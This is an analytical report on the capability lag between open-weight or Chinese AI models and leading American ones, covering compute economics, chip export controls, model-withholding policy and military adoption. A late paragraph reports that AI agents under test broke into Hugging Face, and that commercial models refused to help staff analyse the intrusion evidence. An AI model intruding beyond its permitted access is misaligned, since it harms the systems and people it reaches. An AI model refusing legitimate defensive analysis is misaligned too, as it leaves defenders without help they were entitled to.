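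The change from three months to four is not very reliable. Epoch scores Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 158.2, with a range of about 155 to 166. Each range is wider than the average gap Epoch is measuring.

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, whether open or closed. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, tested three DeepSeek models against four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones on performance, cost and security.

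The next major test, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, produced the most careful estimate of a lag. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two were not public, which makes it less likely that a developer had trained its model on the answers.

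To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

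CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Both sets of results could be accurate, because DeepSeek chose benchmarks on which its model did well.

Later measurements mostly fall between these figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's later page, *Open-weight models*, gives separate results for cyber skills.

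| Model | Evaluator and test | Level matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, general index | Best closed models | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
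| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2 appears three times, with lags between 3.4 and about 6 months. The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of model, so a claim that China is "four months behind" or "eight months behind" means little without the name of the test.

Sources also disagree on whether the lag is growing. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the American lead widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly constant gap. The UK's AI Security Institute sees the gap narrowing, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Ahmed wrote in late November that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese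 models up to nine months behind (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such percentages are easy to misread. On Epoch's index, the 8-point gap between open and closed models is only about 5 per cent of GPT-5.5's score, but it equals the whole advance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

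### Why the real gap may be larger or smaller

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data. Developers may also train for the type of problem that benchmarks contain. Either would make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are consistent with this. It scored 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5.

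Easy tests also hide differences between models. DeepSeek was almost level with the leader on the mathematics benchmarks, but all the models in that comparison scored at least 90 per cent on them, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

A short lag can also mean a wide gap in capability when the leader is improving quickly. yaroslavvb makes this point about GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

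Sometimes a rival's model can make partial progress on a task but can't yet complete it. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how models performed on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious thing an attacker can do with such a flaw is run any code they like on the target. The leading American models managed this for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 managed it for none. Kimi K3 still scored 32 per cent on the benchmark as a whole, which also gives credit for partial progress, so the overall score alone doesn't show that it couldn't yet carry out the most serious kind of attack.

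Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement when it appeared. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. If they are right, the practical gap in early 2025 was wider than benchmark scores suggested, and it has since shrunk by more than the scores suggest.

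Public comparisons also leave out models that developers haven't released. CAISI's eight-month estimate covers only the best publicly released models on each side. If the US or Chinese government can use an unreleased model from one of its own companies, it is further ahead than the estimate indicates.

Other problems bias the estimate in the opposite direction. CAISI tested the leading American models on cyber tasks with some of their safeguards switched off, to see what they could do. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse many of those tasks, whereas GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an exploit in CAISI's tests. An open-weight model that is several months behind may therefore be more useful to a hacker without special access.

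Small choices by the evaluator can also lower the score of a follower's model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics without a set of instructions that Z.ai recommends, so it used them. An evaluator who didn't know about them would have reported a longer lag. CAISI also reproduced some of the developers' results before testing, to check that it had set the models up properly.

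The lag may overstate the military gap, mainly because an older model is good enough for some tasks. A follower can also retrain an open model for its own purposes, which general benchmarks don't measure.

### Who gets access

Brundage and colleagues' 2018 argument relied on open publication, but publishing is a choice, and the leading developers now often choose not to. A company can also finely control what it gives away. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI scores at about 141. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, but kept its weights private.

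In 2026 developers began to restrict who could use their models, as well as who could get the weights. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. The Next Web reports that the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, including NATO, Samsung and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic said it wouldn't offer the model generally until it had safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. In September, according to Axios, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers.

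Restricted access slows a rival more than a closed release does, because the rival can't buy the model's answers and distil them. The rival can still steal the model or develop the capability independently. Anthropic also publicised what Mythos Preview had done, so every other developer now knows that a model can find thousands of serious flaws. This is the vicarious knowledge that Horowitz described, and restricting access to the model doesn't stop it from spreading.

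Restricting access to a model may delay rivals by only months. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months in cyber skills, as Epoch estimates, others will be able to download a model with similar skills about halfway through a year-long restriction. The early evidence is consistent with this. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on the benchmark of browser flaws and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Moonshot released Kimi K3 one month after GLM-5.2, and it scored clearly higher than GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark but still far below Mythos Preview.

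A delay of a few months in getting software matters less to a rival that needs years to adopt it. If an armed force needs five years to reorganise around a new kind of software, withholding the software for another six months extends the wait by a tenth. For a criminal group that can use a hacking tool the day it gets one, the same six months may be most of the wait. Restricting access should therefore do more to protect software users from attackers than to preserve one great power's lead over another.

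A six-month lead has little value to a company that doesn't repair its systems in that time. The Next Web reports that organisations can't repair flaws as fast as Mythos Preview finds them.

A lead of a few months could matter more if AI speeds up research itself. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in submarine detection ten times faster. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and say that how fast an advantage erodes depends partly on the routes by which AI capabilities spread. If the example came true, a lag that looks small today could decide whether one side's submarines can still avoid detection.

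Restriction also has drawbacks for the leader. Allies that aren't on the list of approved organisations have to defend themselves without the model, and private companies mostly decide who goes on the list. In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked developers to submit their most capable models for government cyber testing up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to stop a release.

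American companies and officials also control only American models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and Kimi K3 then surpassed it in cyber skills. A country that can neither train a leading model nor get approval to use Mythos Preview can still download an open-weight model, and the best one now comes from a Chinese company. If that company stopped publishing weights, the country would keep the version it already had but would need another source for the next one.

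## What copied software costs to run, and the arithmetic of catching up

Running a copied model is cheap for a government whose work fits on a few servers. Cost becomes a constraint when an armed force wants to run the model on a very large scale or use a lot of computation on each hard problem. A country that wants its own model must also pay to train it, and how far it falls behind depends on how quickly training gets cheaper.

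### The bill for one copied model

The French company Mistral previewed its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company put the weights online on 29 October. The licence lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially, though news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that a company needs a separate agreement to sell access to others. That requirement would presumably not deter a hostile army.

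The model has about 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the file is about 1,000 gigabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. But to run the model at a useful speed, the owner normally has to load the whole file into the memory of specialised chips called accelerators or GPUs. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 chip and 80 gigabytes for the older H100, so holding the file takes eight H200s or 13 H100s. The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on. Mistral's examples all use eight GPUs, according to news.at.

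Large 4 uses about 52 billion of its parameters for each step. Its designers divided much of the model into 128 sub-networks, called experts, and each step uses four of them plus one that is always active. This cuts the arithmetic by about 95 per cent compared with a model of the same size that used every parameter. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next step may use different experts.

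Compression reduces the memory the model needs. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral also published a 4-bit version of about 610 gigabytes, which needs four of NVIDIA's newer B200 or B300 chips. Others have compressed the model to between 233 and 378 gigabytes, small enough for the most expensive Apple desktop computers, but Lautier found no public measurement of how much ability the model loses.

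Suppose an intelligence service wants to run 10,000 agents, each a copy of the model working through a long task by itself, and each agent writes a million tokens a day. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, the service would pay $21,000 a day, or about $7.7 million a year.

Agents also read text, for which Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens, or $0.07 if the model has recently processed the same text. If each agent reads ten tokens for every one it writes, input adds between $7,000 and $70,000 a day, so reading could easily cost more than writing. The highest total, $91,000 a day, is about $33 million a year, or 0.25% of the price of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford. Most governments could afford that, though a small criminal group might not.

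The cost grows in proportion to use. A thousand times as much output would cost $7.7 billion a year, more than half the price of the carrier.

A state also can't rely on buying inference from a foreign company during a war, because the company or its government may cut off the service, so it needs its own chips and electricity. Ten thousand agents using a million tokens a day each would need about 116,000 tokens a second. NVIDIA claims that its GB200 system can produce over 5 million tokens a second per megawatt with Mistral Large 3, a smaller model than Large 4, and that it performs up to ten times better than the H200. If those figures held for this workload, the agents would need about 23 kilowatts on the newer chips and perhaps 230 on the older ones. These are a vendor's best results, and Large 4 would need more power, but they show that two states with the same file could need very different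 amounts of electricity to run it, depending on their chips.

The price of a token is also a poor guide to the price of finishing a task. On one test of coding agents, Large 4 scored 48 per cent and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 49, but Mistral reports that Large 4 used 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of the cost of a simulated cyberattack that uses 100 million tokens: about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are advertised prices, and a cheap run is of little use if the model can't finish the attack.

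Other models need far more or far less hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes. Small models like these matter for drones and other weapons that can't carry much computing hardware.

### Longer reasoning makes the same file more capable

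Models such as o1-preview and R1 do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, which uses more compute. A follower with the same weights as the leader may therefore get worse answers if it lacks the compute to let the model reason for as long.

Pruet and colleagues point out that this also makes it harder to know what a model can do. A model may fail at a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when its owner spends enough to let it reason longer. An evaluator with few chips could conclude that a model is harmless when a state with more chips could use it to do damage.

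A simple calculation shows how compute can separate two users of one file. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in an enemy program on each attempt, and that the user can check automatically whether an attempt worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n.

With the same software, a follower that can run 10 attempts succeeds 40 per cent of the time, while a leader that can run 100 succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time.

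The advantage disappears if both sides can make enough attempts. With 100 attempts against 1,000, each side is almost certain to succeed. Real attempts also aren't independent, since a model may misinterpret a problem the same way in all 1,000 attempts. Extra compute helps most when a task is hard but possible and the user can recognise a good answer.

It is uncertain how much national power this adds up to. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than 5 million GPUs dedicated to AI, which could in a single day produce several times the text of every book ever written. They say output on that scale has not changed the foundations of a nation's power, either because AI is not yet capable enough or because nobody has found a way to make it do so. They list the military value of inference compute as an open question. A state with five times as many chips can run five times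 as many agents, but it may not have five times as much useful work for them.

### Deriving the lag

A rival that can't or won't copy a model can train its own. If a model's capability depends on the compute used in training and on how efficiently the developer uses it, a short calculation gives the time the rival needs to catch up.

Suppose the leader reaches some capability today with an amount of compute C, and the rival has only C/r. If r is 10, the rival has a tenth of what the leader used. Better methods reduce the compute needed for that capability by a factor g each year, so after t years it takes C/g^t. Meanwhile the rival's compute grows by a factor h each year, to (C/r)h^t. The rival catches up with the leader's original capability when it has enough:

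(C/r)h^t = C/g^t, so (gh)^t = r, and t = ln r / ln(gh).

If the leader has ten times the rival's compute (r = 10) and the rival's compute doesn't grow (h = 1), the lag is 2.1 years when g is 3, 1.3 years when g is 6, and 0.6 years when g is 60. The lag is proportional to the logarithm of r, so a rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits twice as long as one with a tenth.

The formula gives the time needed to reach a capability the leader already has. By then the leader will normally have something better. The formula also leaves out data, engineers and failed experiments, so the rival will take longer if it lacks data or engineers, or if some of its experiments fail.

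### How fast training gets cheaper

Some of the older evidence puts g at around 3. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. For language models, the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, which implies a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

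These are falls in cost, so they reflect both better methods and cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year, and that computation per dollar doubled every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. The 2.5 belongs in g, and the 1.4 belongs in h because a rival with a fixed budget can buy that much more compute each year. Putting the whole fall in cost into g and then adding growth from cheaper chips to h would count the chips twice.

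More recent estimates differ widely. Ho and colleagues put g at about 6 in December 2025. In an analysis the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that g might be as high as 60 for developers catching up with existing capabilities.

High estimates of g may partly reflect followers learning from leaders. A company that distils a better model may need much less compute than it would have needed alone, and comparing released models to calculate g counts that saving as progress in efficiency. A g of 60 might therefore be right for a follower that can distil but far too high for one that can't.

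The falling price of using models also gives indirect support for a low g. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After trying to remove the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. The support is indirect because inference can get cheaper without training getting cheaper, and because prices also depend on sellers' profit margins.

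### What a four-month lag implies

Given a measured lag, the same formula also gives the difference in compute that would explain it. The figures below assume the rival's compute stays constant.

| Annual fall in compute needed (g) | Lag if r = 10 | Lag if r = 5 | r implied by a four-month lag | Extra lag from halving the rival's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 1.4 | 8 months |
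| 6 | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 1.8 | 5 months |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 3.9 | 2 months |

If g is 3 or 6, an average lag of four months implies that followers have more than half as much compute as the leaders. That seems too high for China. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. These shares suggest an r of about 5, although they are national totals and a single Chinese company might concentrate more of its chips on one model.

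With r at 5 and g at 6, a rival working alone would lag by about 11 months. To cut the lag to four months, the rival would have to reduce the compute it needs by a further factor of about 2.7. Distillation, published methods and engineers who change employers could together make that possible. The calculation doesn't show how much each contributes, and even the total depends on a rough value for r.

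The longer estimates of the lag can be explained with much less copying. If r is 5, an eight-month lag requires gh to be about 11, which a rival that nearly doubled its compute every year would reach with g at 6. The test that put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind is therefore consistent with a developer that does most of its own work, while the four-month average suggests either copying or a very high g.

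Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on perhaps a tenth of the compute, which is harder to explain without copying. Under the formula, that requires gh to be about 100. Methods may improve as fast as MIRI suggests, Moonshot may have learned a good deal from other companies' models, or Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's compute may be wrong.

The lag can grow. Pilz and colleagues report that large developers were doubling their spending on training compute every two years. If the rival's budget stays flat while both sides benefit from cheaper chips, r grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. With g at 3, that adds about three months to the lag every year. The rival has to keep increasing its budget to stop the lag from growing.

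### What chip controls can and can't do

The United States relaxed part of its controls on chip exports to China in January 2026, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The government used to presume that it would refuse licences for H200-class chips, but now considers applications from eligible Chinese users case by case. Under guidance from May, a buyer headquartered in China still needs a licence, wherever the chips are going.

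Controls can lengthen the lag in training by raising r or lowering h, but the effect is logarithmic. Halving a rival's compute adds about eight months if g is 3, and only two months if g is 60. The American government would have to halve it again to gain the same delay a second time.

The controls affect use more directly, because a rival with half as many chips can run half as many agents. Denying it the newest chips also raises its electricity bill, judging by NVIDIA's comparison of the GB200 and the H200. So the controls may do more to limit how much a rival can use AI during a long war than to keep it from having a good model. This assumes that the rival can't rent chips abroad, smuggle them or make its own.

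Chip controls may slow the training of future models but, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes, they can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights it has already trained. Controls also do little against a user who needs only a few chips. Eight H200s can hold Mistral Large 4, and governments will find it much harder to keep eight chips from a determined state than to keep 80,000 from it. A few servers would be enough for careful work on a small number of targets, such as looking for flaws in one enemy air defence system.

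Export controls are therefore a poor way to stop a state from obtaining a particular dangerous capability. They are better suited to limiting the scale at which a large rival can use it, and they work best for tasks where more compute keeps producing better results.

### Cheaper AI helps the leader too

Falling costs help both followers and whoever spends the most. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, because reaching it takes less money over time. The performance effect means that a given amount of money buys better performance, which helps every developer, including the leader.

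They write performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f combines the price of chips with the efficiency of the methods, and it rises over time. Suppose a capability becomes possible when p reaches 50. This year that costs $1 billion, so only the leader has it. Two years later it costs $100 million, and a middle-sized company can afford it. A university group gets there later still. But the leader is still spending $1 billion, which now buys performance well above 50 and perhaps a capability nobody else has.

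Access can therefore spread continuously without making states more equal in capability. Many states will quickly acquire last year's best capability, but the same few will still have this year's best.

The model initially assumes that every actor benefits equally from better methods and uses only what it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are too simple. Leading developers have become secretive, which favours them over followers. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Open-weight releases and theft favour followers, because they let followers use a model without investing in training it.

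### When a constant lead stops protecting the leader

A six-month lead loses its value once the leader reaches a task's performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model can add almost nothing. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, the ceiling weakens the performance effect but leaves the access effect unchanged, so followers catch up.

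A ceiling can also be practical. If a drone needs only to tell a tank from a lorry, a model that can also identify the year the tank was built doesn't make the drone a better weapon. Many narrow military tasks may be like this, at least until the enemy starts using camouflage and decoys, which make the task harder and may make the better model useful again.

Even if performance reaches a ceiling, the leader may be able to run more copies, and a small difference can decide the result when two sides compete directly. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster firm can take most of the profit. An aerial duel might be similar. Software that can't get any better at recognising targets may still get better at outwitting an opponent who is also improving.

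A lead also protects less if attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. The effect varied widely between weapons, and missiles were among those that probably favour the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also described cases in which growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. Flaws in software show how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The number that the attacker finds and the defender has missed is, on average,

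100 × q × (1 − q).

When q is 0.1, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. When both sides get better tools and q rises to 0.5, the attacker has 25. If q reaches 0.99, the attacker has only one, because the defender has found nearly everything. As equally good tools spread to both sides, the program becomes more dangerous to use at first and then safer.

A lead helps the defender throughout. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the attacker's older model finds half of them. If the defender's newer model, searching independently, finds 90 per cent, the attacker has about 5 left to use, compared with 25 if the defender also found only half. But this depends on the defender repairing flaws quickly, and one remaining flaw may be enough for a serious attack.

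In biology, the better model may not help much. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. In that case, a state with a year's lead would be exposed as soon as followers could design such an agent. It could use the year to stockpile protective equipment and improve its hospitals, but it couldn't rely on its better software to win.

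### Whom a developer delays by withholding a model

If a lead gives developers time, they might hold back a dangerous model while defenders prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* tests this idea with a mathematical model and argues that withholding delays only those who have no other way to get something comparable. A hostile state can steal, distil or build a substitute, but a hospital with two computer specialists usually can't.

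The paper gives each group a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of obtaining a substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ. In its example, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of that group that gains something from a public release.

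After one year, 39 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so releasing the model would help a larger share of the defenders. But it would also help almost every opportunistic attacker, since people with few resources are very unlikely to find a substitute themselves. A release could therefore make a country safer from hostile states but more vulnerable to criminals.

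One compromise is to give selected defenders the model some time before everyone else. This helps only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With the paper's values for the speed of defenders (μ = 2.5) and adversaries (λ = 0.95), a head start of four months succeeds about half the time. Extending it to 1.72 years, the best length in the paper's example, raises the chance of success to 72 per cent. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ = 4), a one-year head start gives only an 11 per cent chance. Even an unlimited head start would barely improve on that, because the adversaries usually finish before the defenders.

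The paper also compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Public release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, permanent control of the model in 18.3 per cent, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent control rose to 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4 per cent.

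A government can't use this model to decide which policy to choose. The model's rates are illustrative, not estimated from data. It assumes that groups obtain substitutes independently, though one large leak could supply everybody on the same day. It also measures harm to society, not the balance of power between two states. It is more useful for identifying what someone would have to measure before claiming that withholding an AI model gains time.

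Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also slow defenders, as they did in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. Nobody has measured how often safeguards slow defenders in this way.

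### If AI speeds up AI research

All of this assumes that followers' methods can improve as fast as the leader's. The leader might instead use its best model to improve the next one, keep the results secret and widen its lead. Pilz and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote. A leader with capable AI could run many automated researchers, whose discoveries would let it run even more of them on the same compute.

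Segal thinks the gap between the AI powers and their followers could widen. He writes that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up if developing a model still takes huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if advanced models can rapidly improve themselves.

The lag formula shows what this would take. If the leader's secret methods make its compute a times as effective as anyone else's, the lag becomes

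ln(ra) / ln(gh).

With g at 6, a secret that doubles effectiveness adds about five months to the leader's advantage until rivals learn or rediscover it. To pull away permanently, the leader has to make new secret discoveries faster than the old ones leak.

AI research tools spread too, so a follower can use last year's model to speed up its own work, which raises g and shortens the lag. The lag could therefore last fewer months than before and still cover more progress.

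The public measurements from 2026 don't show the leaders pulling away in general. If only the leaders had sped up, the lag behind them should have widened. British tests found it shrinking on cyber tasks, though the American test of DeepSeek V4 Pro found the United States' lead growing.

Mistral is some evidence against the claim that middle powers can't keep up, though its Large 4 model still appears to be well behind the leaders. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA chips in European data centres, according to Lautier, and three weeks of further training raised the model's score on one coding test from 28 to 41 per cent, a point ahead of GLM-5.3. But it ranked only fifth among open-weight models on a general index. Mistral also published blind comparisons of code, in which graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 per cent of cases.

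A breakaway would also be hard to see from outside at first, because the leader would have good reason to keep its best model for its own research. The lack of a widening gap in 2026 suggests that self-improvement had not yet put followers out of reach, but it is much weaker evidence about the next few years. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for their February paper and found nobody who felt confident predicting how this would turn out.

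## What an armed force must add before software becomes power

A rival that has copied a model and found the chips to run it still has to change what its soldiers and officers do. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. He calls this adoption capacity. Copying a model saves a state some of the money but does not make its organisation any more able to change.

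### Money and disruption

How much money a state needs depends on what each unit of hardware costs and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Civilian customers pay for much of a commercial technology's development, so more armed forces can afford it, and sooner.

The need to reorganise is harder to measure. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz asks whether an innovation disrupts what an armed force regards as its critical task, and whether it threatens the status of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force. A better radio probably does neither, but a drone that replaces fighter pilots threatens the careers of the officers who would have to approve it.

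Cost and disruption can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. The table simplifies the theory, and the examples are rough.

| Cost to the armed force | Disruption | How it spreads | Who gains most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Quickly and widely | Nobody for long | Mass-produced rifles |
| High | Low | Slowly, among states that can pay | States that are already rich and powerful | Nuclear weapons |
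| Low | High | Equipment quickly, skilled use slowly | Whoever reorganises first, sometimes a challenger | Railways, rifles and telegraphs used together |
| High | High | Very slowly | The few states that can both pay and reorganise | Aircraft carriers |

Nuclear weapons also show that states don't always build the weapons they can. According to a review of his book from Air University Press, Horowitz holds that the enormous cost of nuclear weapons has always slowed their spread, although even a crude bomb makes its owner powerful. But many states that could have built one chose an alliance with the United States instead.

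An AI model can belong in more than one row of the table, depending on how it is used. Project Maven, a US military programme, uses algorithms to analyse drone video. Horowitz considers it fairly easy to adopt because it saves analysts time without changing anyone's rank or mission. Software for managing a whole battle would probably require new specialists, different training, and promotion for officers who understand both operations and algorithms. Two armies with the same model could therefore be equally good at using it to analyse video but differ greatly in how well they use it to manage a battle.

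Horowitz cites work by Stephen Rosen, a scholar of military innovation, showing that armed forces need to promote people with the new expertise to adopt an innovation. Dotterrer's complaint that the US Army promotes its AI-trained officers less readily than others therefore concerns the Army's ability to adopt AI as well as the officers' careers.

### Europe's railways and Britain's aircraft carrier

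Waltz expected states to catch up with one another faster than this. He reasoned that states compete for security and so copy what works for the strongest. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, quote his claim that the leading powers' weapons come to look "much the same all over the world." He may have been right about that, but states with similar weapons may not be equally powerful. Armies sometimes copy the appearance of a strong force without much benefit. Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army, which after independence modelled itself on more powerful armies even where this wasn't in its interest.

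In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. According to Horowitz, the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project power rapidly. Moving an army to the frontier by rail required planning which regiment would board which train, and telegraphed orders helped only if the officers who received them knew what to do. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and, with its German allies, France in 1870–71.

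The inputs weren't exactly equal. In 1866 Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle that fired much faster than the Austrians' muzzle-loaders. But the French had a better rifle than the Prussians in 1870 and still lost.

Prussia's methods spread too, but later than the equipment, as other armies reorganised to take similar advantage of the same technologies. By then Prussia had defeated two great powers, so a lead that ends when rivals reorganise can still last long enough to win a war.

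The history of the aircraft carrier suggests that being first is not enough. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918. It was also the best navy in the world at using battleships, so it wanted carriers mainly to launch aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and attack the enemy by itself. This use of carriers transformed naval warfare.

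The earlier formula defines a lead as the time to copy, plus the rival's time to adopt, minus the leader's time to adopt. Britain lost its head start because it took so long to adopt carriers itself. Its rivals only had to be quicker than the Royal Navy to accept what a carrier was for.

A navy may know how it wants to use an aircraft carrier and still be unable to do so. The crew has to operate the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with other vessels. Horowitz writes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed, and that by 2018 China was only beginning to be good at them after two decades of work.

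Copying can also change what a weapon is good for. The machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it. Horowitz notes that once both sides had machine guns and barbed wire, the result was the trench stalemate of the First World War. A follower that copies a leader's AI might therefore remove the leader's advantage without gaining it.

### Why the leader may be slow

The history of the aircraft carrier suggests why disruption can favour a challenger. Officers in the leading armed force were promoted for being good at the existing way of fighting, and while that force seems to be ahead, it is hard to prove to them that it must change. Horowitz warns that leading militaries can believe they are ahead until the moment their lack of imagination matters.

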